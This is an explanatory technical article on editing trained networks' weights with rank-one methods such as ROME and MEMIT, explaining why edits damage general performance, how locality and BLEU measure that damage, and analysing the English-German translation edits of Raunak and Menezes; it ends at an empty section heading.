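# Why local edits to a network's weights reduce its general performance, and the constraints proposed to prevent it

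## What is a weight edit, and what counts as damage to the rest of the model?

A weight edit is a direct change to a trained neural network's parameters, meant to alter one specific behaviour, such as repeating an outdated fact, mistranslating a word or mislabelling a photograph, while leaving everything else the network does unchanged. Often the edit corrects its target but also makes the network worse at unrelated tasks. How severe this damage appears depends considerably on how it is measured.

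A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them are entries in matrices. The simplest component that uses such a matrix, W, is a linear layer, which takes a vector x and returns the product Wx. The layer applies the same W to every input, so changing W to correct the output for one input generally changes the output for others too.

The transformer, the architecture of nearly all current translation and language models, alternates attention layers, which carry information between the words of a text, with feed-forward layers, which process each word position separately. A feed-forward layer transforms the vector x at each position with a matrix W₁, applies a simple nonlinear function σ, and maps the result back with a second matrix W₂, so its output is W₂σ(W₁x). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats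 W₂ as a memory whose input vector is a key and whose output vector is a value. These are unrelated to the keys and values of attention. The paper's editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes W₂ in a single layer so that one chosen key returns a new value.

Translation models usually have two halves. An encoder processes the whole source sentence, and a decoder generates the translation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the encoder's output. A language model such as GPT-2 has a single stack of layers, which predicts the next token from the tokens before it. An edit to an encoder therefore changes how the model represents the source sentence before the decoder generates any of the translation, while an edit to a language model changes layers that both process the prompt and continue it.

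### Why anyone would edit weights

*Rank-One Editing of Encoder-Decoder Models* (Raunak and Menezes, 2022) gives an example from an English-German system, which translated "I live 10 yards away from here" as "Ich möchte 10 Meter von hier leben". The unit is wrong, since a yard is about 0.91 metres. The German also says "I would like to live" instead of "I live", which is a separate mistake. Errors like this barely lower an average score, so people find them through use or with special detectors. A rule-based detector for physical units in *SALTED* (2022) found this one. Its rules had to be refined by hand. For example, an early version flagged the German "Morgen" as a wrong translation of "acres" because the word was missing from its table of permitted translations.

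Retraining with extra examples would probably fix "yards", but this model was trained on 48.2 million sentence pairs, and repeating that for one noun would be unreasonable. A lookup table that overrides the model's output on known bad inputs needs much less computation. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) points out that such a table is not robust to small changes in the input. For example, an entry for "10 yards away" does nothing for "12 yards away". A blanket rule that replaces "Meter" with "Yards" would be worse, because it would spoil every sentence that is about metres.

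One could also fine-tune the model by running a few more steps of ordinary training on the corrected sentence alone. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that this tends to overfit, even with a limit on how far the weights may move. The model learns the sentence but fails on rewordings of it, and its behaviour changes elsewhere. Dedicated editing methods are meant to need little more computation than the table and still work on sentences nobody has listed.

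### What an editor has to do

Sinitsin and colleagues define an editor as a function that takes the network's parameters and a constraint and returns new parameters. They set three requirements for it.

- **Reliability:** the edited network must satisfy the constraint. In translation, the desired German sentence must get a higher probability than any alternative.
- **Locality:** the edit should change as little as possible otherwise. For a classifier, they measure this as the share of inputs in a control set on which the prediction changes.
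- **Efficiency:** the edit should need little time and memory. Their own edits to image classifiers took under 150 milliseconds each.

Reliability and locality can conflict. An editor that does nothing is perfectly local but leaves the error in place, while an edit that makes the network answer "Yards" to every question corrects the error but ruins its other answers.

That list doesn't cover "12 yards away". Mitchell and colleagues also require what they call generality, which means that after an edit on "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", the model should answer "Who is the UK PM?" correctly too. "Paraphrase success" is a less ambiguous name for this.

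Paraphrase success, locality and general performance are easy to confuse, but each has its own test. To test paraphrase success, one translates new sentences that contain "yards" and checks the unit. To test locality, one picks sentences the edit should leave alone, perhaps "The pool is 50 metres long", and checks that their translations have not changed. General performance is the model's score on a held-out test set chosen without regard to yards. The damage discussed here is the drop in that score after an edit, called the generalisation loss.

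The literature uses its terms inconsistently. Raunak and Menezes report test-set scores under the heading "Generalization", while *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for success on rewordings. "Specificity" means locality in Meng and colleagues but success on the edited prompt in *MuEdit* (2026). *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) divides locality into other facts about the edited entity and everything further away, and includes mathematical reasoning and sentiment analysis in the second category. Other recent papers measure general ability separately from locality. *SCAN* (2026) uses broad benchmarks such as MMLU, a multi-subject exam, and *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) uses four downstream tasks.

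Papers differ even in how they measure efficacy, the share of targeted cases that an edit corrects. Meng and colleagues compute it on the edited statement alone. For "yards", Raunak and Menezes wrote ten inputs with the same error and counted how many the edit repaired, so their efficacy score partly measures what others would call paraphrase success.

### BLEU, perplexity and drawdown

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human reference. It is calculated by finding what fraction of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the reference, then taking the geometric mean of the four fractions, with a penalty if the output is too short. If the reference is "Ich wohne 10 Yards von hier entfernt." and the output has "Meter" in place of "Yards", then 7 of 8 single words match (counting the full stop as a word), as do 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6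 triples and 1 of 5 runs of four. The product of those fractions is 1/16 and its fourth root is 1/2, so the BLEU score is 50. One wrong word halves the score because every pair, triple and run of four that contains it also fails to match.

In practice, BLEU is computed from counts pooled over a whole test set, so repairing a single noun barely changes the score. A change in test-set BLEU after the "yards" edit therefore reflects almost entirely the edit's effect on other sentences.

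A fall of one BLEU point is weak evidence that readers would notice any difference. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar et al., 2024) compared metric differences with human judgements on 6,530 pairs of translation systems. A difference of 0.27 BLEU points agreed with the human ranking about half the time, a difference of 1.06 points about 65% of the time, and a difference of 2.34 points 80% of the time. No difference in the data reached 90% agreement.

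Those figures average over very different pairs of systems. When one system was an improved version of the other, a 2-point gap matched human judgement about 90% of the time, against roughly 55% for unrelated systems. An edited model and its original differ in very few weights, so they seem closer to the first case, and a one-point difference in BLEU between them is probably more meaningful than the averages suggest. I would not rely heavily on this, because Kocmi and colleagues studied upgrades, not damage, and lacked the data to check whether a point means the same at 20 BLEU as at 60. They also advise against using BLEU as the main metric now that there are better, learned metrics. These caveats don't cast doubt on the worst case in the translation study, a fall from 32.9 to 17.4.

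Language models continue text and usually have no reference text to match, so the common measure for them is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token of some human-written text. Lower perplexity is better. If a model gives the tokens of a two-token text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had spread its probability evenly over four options for each token. If an edit lowers the second probability to 1/32, the perplexity rises to 8.

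In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) proposed perplexity as a quick way to detect damaged models, since running a full set of benchmarks after every edit takes too long. They edited three language models to produce versions with many different levels of perplexity, measured on sentences from books, Wikipedia and web pages, and found that task performance generally fell as perplexity rose. They intend the measure for detecting drastic changes in one model, not for ranking different models.

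Drawdown is the average loss of test-set performance caused by an edit, in whatever unit the task uses. Suppose three edits, each applied to a fresh copy of a model with a BLEU score of 33.0, leave the copies at 32.9, 32.8 and 30.3. The losses are 0.1, 0.2 and 2.7, so the drawdown is 1.0. The average can therefore be small even when a few edits cause most of the damage. In Sinitsin and colleagues' translation experiment, ordinary gradient-based edits to a model with a BLEU score of 34.77 had a drawdown of 0.76, and training the model beforehand to tolerate edits reduced this to as little as 0.17. Mitchell and colleagues use the same term for a rise in perplexity or a fall in accuracy.

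### Why a good locality score can hide damage

Editing papers most often cite locality as evidence that an edit is harmless, but the score depends heavily on which prompts the tester picks. A popular source of prompts is zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a set of questions about named entities. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 zsRE records, each with a fact to edit, a rewording and one unrelated fact. They concluded that the score on the unrelated facts is "not a sensitive measure of model damage". The unrelated facts are drawn from a huge number of possible facts, whereas an edit's unintended effects are most likely to appear on similar subjects.

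They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert, with prompts about neighbouring subjects whose true answers should not change. For example, one edit changes Pierre Curie's field to medicine, and a prompt then asks about the physicist Robert Millikan. A model edited with MEND, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, answered that Millikan also worked in medicine.

The table gives Meng and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Constrained fine-tuning limits how much each weight can change. KE (KnowledgeEditor) and MEND train a helper network to turn a requested edit into a weight update.

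| Method | Accuracy on unrelated zsRE facts (%) | Neighbouring subjects intact, CounterFact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.2 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 23.2 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 23.4 | 70.3 |
| KE | 24.9 | 30.9 |
| MEND | 24.1 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 24.2 | 75.4 |

On zsRE, the edits appear to do no harm, and KE even scores higher than the unedited model. On CounterFact's neighbouring subjects, KE scores worst of the five. Part of the gap between the columns arises because CounterFact edits insert claims to which the model had assigned low probability, which is harder than the typical zsRE edit. The zsRE column is also a weak test of damage because the model was only 24.2% accurate before editing, which left little correct behaviour to destroy.

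Neighbouring prompts are an improvement, but they can still miss damage. The CounterFact score counts a prompt as intact if the true answer remains more probable than the answer the edit inserted, so a model that now ranks some third, wrong answer highest can still pass. *KLOD* (2026) tested a Llama 3 model and found that flips to the edit's target were a noticeable minority of locality failures on CounterFact and a very small part of them on zsRE, which suggests that this gap matters. The prompts can also miss damage that appears when the edited statement comes first. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) tests for this by putting that statement in front of each neighbouring prompt, so that a question about Montesquieu's native language follows a sentence asserting that somebody else's is English. Edited models can then drift towards the edit's answer on unrelated questions.

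Yang and colleagues report the clearest failure of the locality score, which ranked a broken model above a much less damaged one. They edited GPT-2 XL to output that Microsoft, not Apple, manufactures a product called Motion. The edited model had a perfect locality score of 1, but its perplexity was 6,274.74 and its accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, was 54.6%, where guessing gets 50%. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location from Nashville to Toronto, scored 0 for locality but left the model with a perplexity of 68.38 and 70.8% accuracy on PIQA.

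### One edit, a batch, or a sequence

Damage also depends on how many edits a model receives and in what order. Gu and colleagues distinguish cases by the number of editing operations and the number of corrections in each. A single edit makes one correction, such as "yards", in one operation on the original model. Batch editing makes several corrections in one operation, such as "yards", "acres" and "miles" in the same update. Sequential editing applies operations one after another to the same model, so the "acres" correction starts from weights that the "yards" correction has already changed. The operations in a sequence can themselves be batches.

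MEND handles a batch by computing a separate update for each correction and adding the updates together. Mitchell and colleagues tested this on a question-answering model with 139 million parameters. With one edit, the success rate was 98% and drawdown was 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. With 125 edits at once, success fell to 67% and drawdown rose to 1.2 points.

Results reported over a thousand edits can come from edits made in succession or from separate edits to the original network. Sinitsin and colleagues computed average drawdown on their small image classifier from 1,000 edits, each starting from the original network. That average does not put an upper bound on the drawdown from making the same edits in succession.

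## How does a rank-one edit work, and why does it disturb other inputs?

A rank-one edit shifts every row of a weight matrix along a single direction. The editor chooses that direction so that one input produces a new output while the outputs for a sample of other inputs change as little as possible in total. Those other outputs generally still change, by an amount that can be calculated exactly for a single layer.

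### The layer as a memory

ROME treats a layer as a memory of keys and values, an idea that comes from the linear associative memory developed by Teuvo Kohonen and others in the early 1970s. In general, such a memory is only approximate, so Wk is close to the value v stored for the key k. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used this idea to edit networks that generate images, and Meng and colleagues adapted the method to language models.

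Storage is perfect if the keys are orthogonal (at right angles) and all have length one. W can then be the sum v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …, where kᵀ is the key written as a row. Multiplying W by k₂ gives v₁(k₁ᵀk₂) + v₂(k₂ᵀk₂) + …. The dot product of two different keys is zero and that of a key with itself is one, so only v₂ remains. Adding a new pair doesn't change the values retrieved for the old keys if the new key is orthogonal to all of them.

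At most N keys with N dimensions can be orthogonal to one another. In GPT-2 XL, the edited matrix takes keys with 6,400 dimensions and receives one for every token of every text, so it soon receives more keys than can all be orthogonal.

With more keys than dimensions, the memory has to compromise. Let the columns of K be the keys and the columns of V the values. The best W minimises ‖WK − V‖², the sum of all squared errors, and it satisfies the equation WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The matrix KKᵀ is the key covariance, C. It records how heavily the keys use each input direction. (Strictly speaking, a covariance would first subtract the average key, which these methods do not do.)

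### Deriving the edit

Suppose the key k∗ should now return v∗. In ROME, k∗ is the average key at the last token of the subject's name, taken over several random preceding texts, and v∗ comes from a search for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. Bau and colleagues ask for the matrix W′ that

minimises ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k∗ = v∗.

The new pair must hold exactly, and the old pairs should fit as well as they still can. The standard way to solve such a problem is to add a vector of unknowns, Λ, with one entry for each output dimension, which enforces the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to W′ to zero gives

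W′C = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ.

The original matrix satisfies WC = VKᵀ. Subtracting this leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, and multiplying by the inverse of C gives the update:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ.

To find Λ, substitute this into the constraint W′k∗ = v∗:

Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

The numerator is the residual, the difference between the value the edit wants and the value the layer currently returns. The denominator is a single number, so Λ points the same way as the residual. Multiplying the key k∗ by C⁻¹ shrinks its components along heavily used directions relative to those along rarely used ones. The resulting vector, C⁻¹k∗, depends only on the key and C, so one can compute the direction of the edit before choosing the new value.

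The update has rank one because each of its rows is a multiple of the same row vector, (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ. In GPT-2 XL the matrix has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, so the edit can change about 10 million weights, but 8,000 numbers determine all the changes. The output does not change for an input orthogonal to C⁻¹k∗.

A gradient step on a single example also produces a rank-one update, but its rows are multiples of k∗ itself. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) derives this for fine-tuning on a new fact. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore does not adjust for how heavily other inputs use the direction it changes.

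### How far the other outputs move

For any other key k, the edit moves the layer's output by

(W′ − W)k = Λ(k∗ᵀC⁻¹k).

This is the interference. To get the total disturbance, square the length of this change and add it up over all the sampled keys. The sum is |Λ|² k∗ᵀC⁻¹(KKᵀ)C⁻¹k∗. Since KKᵀ is C, one C cancels one C⁻¹, and inserting the formula for Λ leaves

total disturbance = |v∗ − Wk∗|² / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

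Any other change to W that achieves the same edit disturbs the sampled outputs at least this much.

The numerator grows with the square of the residual, so doubling the residual quadruples the disturbance. This is one reason to expect that overwriting a high-confidence answer will disturb other inputs more than adjusting an answer that was already plausible under the model, although the residual is a distance between vectors and need not track confidence closely. The disturbance is also large if k∗ lies along a direction that many other keys use, because the denominator is then small.

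### An example with two directions

For example, in a layer with two inputs and one output, W is a single row of two weights. Four of the five stored keys are (1,0) and the other is (0,1), so C is a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. The edit should raise the output for k∗ = (1,1) by 1.

Here C⁻¹k∗ = (0.25, 1) and k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ = 1.25, so Λ = 1/1.25 = 0.8 and the update is (0.2, 0.8). This changes the output for each of the four common keys by 0.2 and the output for the rare key by 0.8. The total disturbance is 4 × 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.8.

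An update computed without C splits the change equally between the two weights, adding (0.5, 0.5). This also raises the output for (1,1) by 1, and repeated gradient steps on that one example would lead to the same update. But the update moves all five stored outputs by 0.5, so the total squared change is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25.

| Update to the weights | Change for each (1,0) key | Change for the (0,1) key | Total disturbance | Squared size of the update |
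|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8), using C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| (0.5, 0.5), ignoring C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

The larger update does less total damage, so the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect on other inputs. However, the larger update moves the rare key's output by 0.8, which is more than the smaller update does and almost as far as the output the edit was meant to change. Minimising the total damage shifts it onto inputs that are rare in the sample, and a test set of common inputs could easily miss it.

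The disturbance also depends on the edited key's direction. Raising the output for (1,0) by 1 would cause a disturbance of 4, because the outputs for all four common keys must change with it. The same change would cause a disturbance of 1 for (0,1) and 1.6 for a key halfway between them, scaled to length one.

Bau and colleagues tested the restricted direction on a network that generates pictures of churches, with an edit that turned domes into trees. They measured how much 10,000 pictures changed outside the domes, using a perceptual distance that is 0 for identical images. The distance was 0.03 with a rank-one change and 0.45 when they optimised all the weights of the same layer freely. The rank-one change also altered slightly more of the dome pixels (49% against 41%). In a second network, which they edited to produce more smiles, the restriction reduced unwanted change from 0.30 to 0.04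 but made the edit weaker. With the restriction, 84% of faces smiled, compared with 91% without it and 78% before any edit.

These results support restricting an edit to a few directions. They provide less evidence about the role of C, because the comparison was with changes in every direction at once, not with a rank-one change along k∗. The layers contained nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues kept the direction C⁻¹k∗ but found Λ by numerical search rather than with the formula.

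### What the guarantee leaves out

The minimum holds for the keys in C, which ROME estimates from a sample of 100,000 keys that the model produces while processing Wikipedia text. How well the minimum applies to the texts the model later processes depends on whether the sample uses the input directions in the same proportions as those texts. The number of keys does not matter in itself, since doubling C leaves the update unchanged.

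Correcting for C can be worse than not correcting if the sample is unrepresentative. Suppose the keys (1,0) and (0,1) each occur four times in real use, but the sample still contained only one (0,1). The corrected update (0.2, 0.8) then causes a disturbance of 4 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64 = 2.72, while the uncorrected update (0.5, 0.5) causes 2. This may happen when someone edits a model using Wikipedia statistics and then uses it to write code, though how much the keys differ between the two kinds of text has to be measured.

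C must also have an inverse, which requires at least as many independent keys as there are dimensions. If the sample leaves some direction unused, a change along it appears to have no effect on other inputs. (Null-space projection, a constraint proposed for later methods, deliberately confines edits to such directions.) Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, looked for the smallest sample that works. Common practice for MEMIT, a successor to ROME that makes many edits at once, was to use 44 million tokens per layer. Edits worked badly with samples near the theoretical minimum. For GPT-2 XL, about twice the minimum, some 12,800 tokens, gave nearly the same scores for efficacy, paraphrase success and locality as the full sample. Llama-2 7B needed about ten times the minimum to be reliable. Gupta, Lu and colleagues did not measure general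 performance, so a sample large enough for a good locality score could still be too small to protect it.

The derivation also assumes that W was the least-squares optimum before the edit. Training does not ensure this, because it adjusts the whole network to predict text and provides no list of correct values V for one layer to match. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, assumes that training found the optimum and models the unknown stored keys as a random sample of inputs.

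The same update can be derived without assuming that W is optimal. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) do this by replacing V with WK, the layer's current outputs. The edit then changes those outputs as little as possible, whether or not they were right. If W was optimal, this is equivalent to minimizing the total squared error against V, because the edit raises that error by exactly the total squared change in the outputs.

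Their framework also shows how similar ROME and MEMIT are. MEMIT doesn't require the new pair to hold exactly, and instead balances the error on that pair against the disturbance to other inputs. For a single edit, this gives an update in the same direction, C⁻¹k∗, but somewhat shorter. Across 1,000 separate edits to one layer of GPT-2 XL, relaxing the constraint made almost no difference to locality, with 75.3% of neighbouring facts staying intact under ROME and 75.2% under MEMIT.

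Even a small disturbance in one layer can matter, because the formula measures changes in that layer's output, not in the model's answer. For a small change, the later layers together approximately multiply the change by a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. *AG-REPA* (2026) points out, for an audio model, that this multiplication may amplify, preserve or weaken the change. The least-squares problem treats two disturbances of equal length at the edited layer as equally harmful, but if the later layers multiply one by 10 and the other by 0.1, they end up differing a hundredfold in length.

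*From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) measured a related effect in Llama3-8B-Instruct, where MEMIT spreads each edit over layers 4 to 8. Changes that began in earlier layers had turned further in direction by layer 8. The experiment measured only the direction of the intended changes, not their size. Unintended changes pass through the same layers, so they are probably altered too.

### Many edits and overlapping keys

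Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended the single-edit formula to a sequence. They define a coefficient for a pair of keys,

p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ),

which is the share of an edit's residual that reaches another key. In the example above, p is 0.2 for each common key and 0.8 for the rare one. A key always has p = 1 with itself. After n edits, the output for an original key kⱼ has moved by

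p(k₁, kⱼ)r₁ + p(k₂, kⱼ)r₂ + … + p(kₙ, kⱼ)rₙ,

where k₁ to kₙ are the edited keys and each r is the residual at the time of that edit. Edits also interfere with one another. The most recent one is intact, while the first has collected a term from every edit that followed. Since C is computed once from the unedited model, it gives earlier edits no special protection.

An edit leaves another key's output unchanged only if p is zero. Hu and colleagues explain this condition geometrically. Whitening multiplies every key by C^(−1/2), which stretches and shrinks the space until the sampled keys are spread equally in all directions. The coefficient p is zero exactly when the two whitened keys are orthogonal. In the example, k∗ becomes (0.5, 1) after whitening, and the stored keys become (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). The stored keys are orthogonal to each other, but k∗ is orthogonal to neither, so the edit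 changes the output for both.

Hu and colleagues connect such overlap to superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly orthogonal. For example, three dimensions have room for only three orthogonal directions, so if a network represents six features in them, some of the features' directions must overlap. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) describes superposition as a leading account of how language models organise their representations.

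To measure the overlap, Hu and colleagues took 128 facts from CounterFact that all their models completed correctly, recorded the key at the last token of each subject, and computed p for every pair. They did this for every layer of 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They found overlap in every layer. Most values of p fell in a sharp peak near zero, but the distribution had long tails. In the two Llama 3 models, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, while the angles between raw keys did not.

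Larger models appeared to have less overlap. Hu and colleagues base this on the kurtosis of the coefficients, which tended to rise with size within each model family. Kurtosis is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails. It is an awkward measure of overlap because doubling every coefficient would double all the interference but leave the kurtosis unchanged. Their plots for four models are better evidence, since they show the coefficients gathering more tightly around zero as size increases. Wider networks don't necessarily use all their extra width to separate features. In the small artificial model that Guo and colleagues studied, a wider network first represented features that a narrower one had left out.

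The most striking examples come from GPT-J's first layer, where p was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and also for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that the model treats closely related knowledge alike, so that an edit in that layer making Mayakovsky a native speaker of French would do the same to Bukovsky. A simpler explanation is that the names end alike. GPT-J computes attention and the feed-forward step in parallel, so its first feed-forward layer receives only the current token's embedding, the vector that stands for that token. Two subjects that end in the same token therefore have identical keys there, whatever comes before. This would also explain why the coefficients drop straight from 1.00 to 0.13, the value for Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000. ROME edits GPT-2 XL at layer 18, where attention has already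 combined the parts of a name, so these pairs are a poor guide to the overlap that a real edit encounters. The finding that overlap exists in all layers does not depend on them.

Overlap can rule out lossless editing of a layer. If C has an inverse, the total disturbance is greater than zero whenever the residual is nonzero, which is the case for any v∗ other than the value the layer already returns. Some other sampled output must then change, unless all of the disturbance falls on the edited key itself. This argument covers only the outputs of one layer, after a change to that layer's weights alone. The model's answers may stay the same, since a small shift in a vector may not change which word is most probable.

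Whether a shift matters probably depends on how strongly the model represents the affected fact. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) studied networks that learn a series of tasks and found that overlap made features vulnerable mainly while they were new and weakly represented. Strongly represented features survived better, even when they shared directions with others.

How damage builds up over a long sequence of edits is also less settled than Hu and colleagues suggest. They conclude that interference accumulates linearly and eventually tends to infinity, but the terms in the sum are vectors whose measured coefficients average about zero, so many could cancel. If the terms were independent, the typical disturbance after n edits would grow with the square root of n, so a hundred edits would do about ten times the damage of one.

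Linear growth requires the errors to share a component. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes such a case in fine-tuning. The correct answers to the new facts all came from one half of the possible answers, while the model's initial guesses came from both halves. The errors therefore shared a component pointing towards the half with the correct answers, and this component did not cancel when the errors were summed over the facts. A batch of edits that insert similar answers might behave the same way.

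Hu and colleagues also edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME and tracked its confidence in unrelated facts, which fell until the model had forgotten them. Accumulating interference would cause this decline, but so would other kinds of damage. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reports a sharper test in fine-tuning, where the overlap between new and stored keys, measured before training, predicted the order in which facts were forgotten. This is good evidence for interference, although it comes from gradient training rather than ROME.

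If p were zero for every key except k∗, the edit would disturb no other inputs, but it would also fail on every paraphrase, because a reworded question about the same subject produces a slightly different key and the edit affects that key only in proportion to p. *TANSAR* (2026), which builds an external memory of this kind for a language model, also notes that success on paraphrases and unwanted crosstalk between facts both come from correlated keys. For the "yards" correction, p should be close to 1 for "12 yards away" and close to 0 for "The pool is 50 metres long". The formula has no term for this distinction and applies the same coefficient to both sentences, so whether the edit affects them differently depends on the keys the network has already learned.

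## How much translation quality did edits cost?

Raunak and Menezes made the "yards" correction and three others in their English-German system, then measured BLEU on the standard WMT20 test set. The unedited model scored 32.9, and plain rank-one edits lowered the score by 1.7 to 15.5 points. Theirs was the first study of rank-one editing in an encoder-decoder model, although Sinitsin and colleagues had already edited a translation model by other means.

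### Four errors and how the edits worked

Raunak and Menezes trained a Transformer-Big, a large model design widely used for translation, on the WMT20 training data for 300,000 updates. They then picked four inputs that the model translated wrongly.

In one case, the model produced a hallucination, a translation with little connection to the source, which Raunak and Menezes found using a detector for outputs that fall into repeating phrases. In another, the model translated "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses" as "Warum in Peru studieren?", which covers only the question, apparently because it was reproducing a translation memorised during training. In a third, it translated "(DE) Obama Won." as "Obama gewann.", dropping the "(DE)". Raunak and Menezes class this as data poisoning, meaning that a pattern in the training data, not necessarily planted by an attacker, taught the model to make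 the error. Such errors are rare, so they looked for one by reading training outputs. The last error involved the word "yards".

For the hallucination, the researchers checked by hand whether the edited model now translated that one input correctly. The other three errors recur across similar inputs, so the researchers wrote ten test inputs for each error, all of which the unedited model failed.

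ROME finds its new value with a numerical search, but Raunak and Menezes take theirs from the model. Besides the faulty input (the negative example), the person making the edit supplies a positive example, which contains the same words but is translated correctly by the model. For "yards", this is a sentence where the model writes "Yards". The edit changes one feed-forward matrix in the encoder so that the faulty representation of "yards" turns into the correct one. The method needs only one positive example, and nobody has to match the German words to the English ones.

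To choose a layer, they tried the edit on each of the encoder's feed-forward layers, using only 1,000 keys to compute C. The edit had an effect at only a few layers. They then repeated it at the best layer with 100,000 keys. Finally, they applied edit-dropout, which sets randomly chosen parts of the update to zero before adding it to the weights.

| Error | Test inputs | Efficacy with edit-dropout (%) | BLEU without edit-dropout | BLEU with edit-dropout |
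|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 0 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 100 | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Memorisation | 10 | 80 | 19.0 | 31.6 |
| Data poisoning | 10 | 100 | 17.4 | 29.8 |
| Word error ("yards") | 10 | 20 | 31.2 | 32.6 |

### Reading the BLEU scores

The drawdown over the four edits was 8.9 points without edit-dropout and 1.4 with it. Edit-dropout removed between 80% and 91% of the loss in every case, a surprisingly narrow range given that the losses themselves differ ninefold. The poisoning edit still lowered quality by 3.1 points, and the comparisons by Kocmi and colleagues suggest that a gap of that size usually reflects a difference people notice. People may not notice the 0.3-point loss from the "yards" edit.

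Raunak and Menezes repeated the experiments with a million keys and got similar results, so the damage probably doesn't come from having too few keys to compute C. The rank-one formula gives the update that least changes the edited layer's sampled outputs, yet without edit-dropout, a model edited this way still lost almost half its BLEU score. Perhaps even the smallest possible change was large for these keys, or the later layers amplified it. The sampled keys may also have come from text unlike the test set, which a larger sample of the same text wouldn't fix. The experiments can't separate these explanations because they measured only BLEU, not how far any layer's output moved.

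The "yards" edit did the least damage, but it repaired only two of the ten inputs. Raunak and Menezes suspect that the positive and negative examples were too similar in the encoder, and that this kind of error is better corrected in the decoder. If they are right, the residual was small and the edit changed little, which would explain both the limited damage and the few repairs. The small drop in BLEU would then not be evidence that an edit can safely correct a single word.

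The memorisation and poisoning edits may have been so much more harmful than the hallucination edit because their keys overlap with more of the other keys. For example, "(DE)" consists of brackets and capital letters, which occur in all kinds of sentences. Measuring the overlap between the edited key and the others would test this guess and take very little computation.

Raunak and Menezes concluded that even with edit-dropout, the loss in translation quality was significant and that edits need further constraints. They named two but tested neither. One is to limit how far the value representations drift, for which they cite Meng and colleagues. The other is to use constraints from the layers downstream of the edit.

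### How much weight four edits can bear

The authors call their study preliminary. They used only one error for each task and chose it themselves. With ten test inputs, luck could also strongly affect the results. An edit that repaired half of all similar inputs would repair at least eight of the ten about 5% of the time.

The researchers chose the layer where the edit worked best, apparently judging by the same inputs they used for the final score, which probably inflates the efficacy scores. They did not choose it for low damage, so another layer might have repaired nearly as many inputs and lost less BLEU. The search also has a technical problem. The two feed-forward matrices in a standard Transformer-Big take inputs with 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, so with only 1,000 keys, C has no inverse in either case. The search must have relied on a workaround that the paper leaves out.

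More important for anyone who wants to use edit-dropout, Raunak and Menezes don't give the dropout ratio or say whether they enlarged the surviving entries to compensate, as ordinary dropout does. The method chooses entries at random, so two runs of the same edit could give different BLEU scores, but the paper reports only one score per edit.

They also don't report efficacy without edit-dropout. This matters because shrinking any edit towards zero will protect BLEU, but can also weaken the repair. For the hallucination and the poisoned pattern, efficacy with edit-dropout was 100%, so edit-dropout can't have weakened those repairs on the tested inputs. For memorisation, it could have lowered efficacy by at most 20 percentage points. For "yards", the edit without edit-dropout might have fixed all ten inputs, in which case edit-dropout undid most of the repair, or it might have fixed none.

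The paper's text and pseudocode also contradict each other. According to the text, the edit moves the negative representation to the positive one, so the key should come from the negative example and the value from the positive example. The pseudocode reverses them. Following it literally would teach the layer to represent a correctly translated "yards" like the mistranslated one. Since the edits did repair errors, the labels in the pseudocode are probably swapped, but a replication would have to try both versions.

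None of this casts much doubt on the main finding that a rank-one edit to one encoder matrix can ruin a translation model. Losses of 13.9 and 15.5 points are far too large to be noise. Four edits are too few, however, to tell how often such an edit does this much damage.

### Wrong languages and endless repetition

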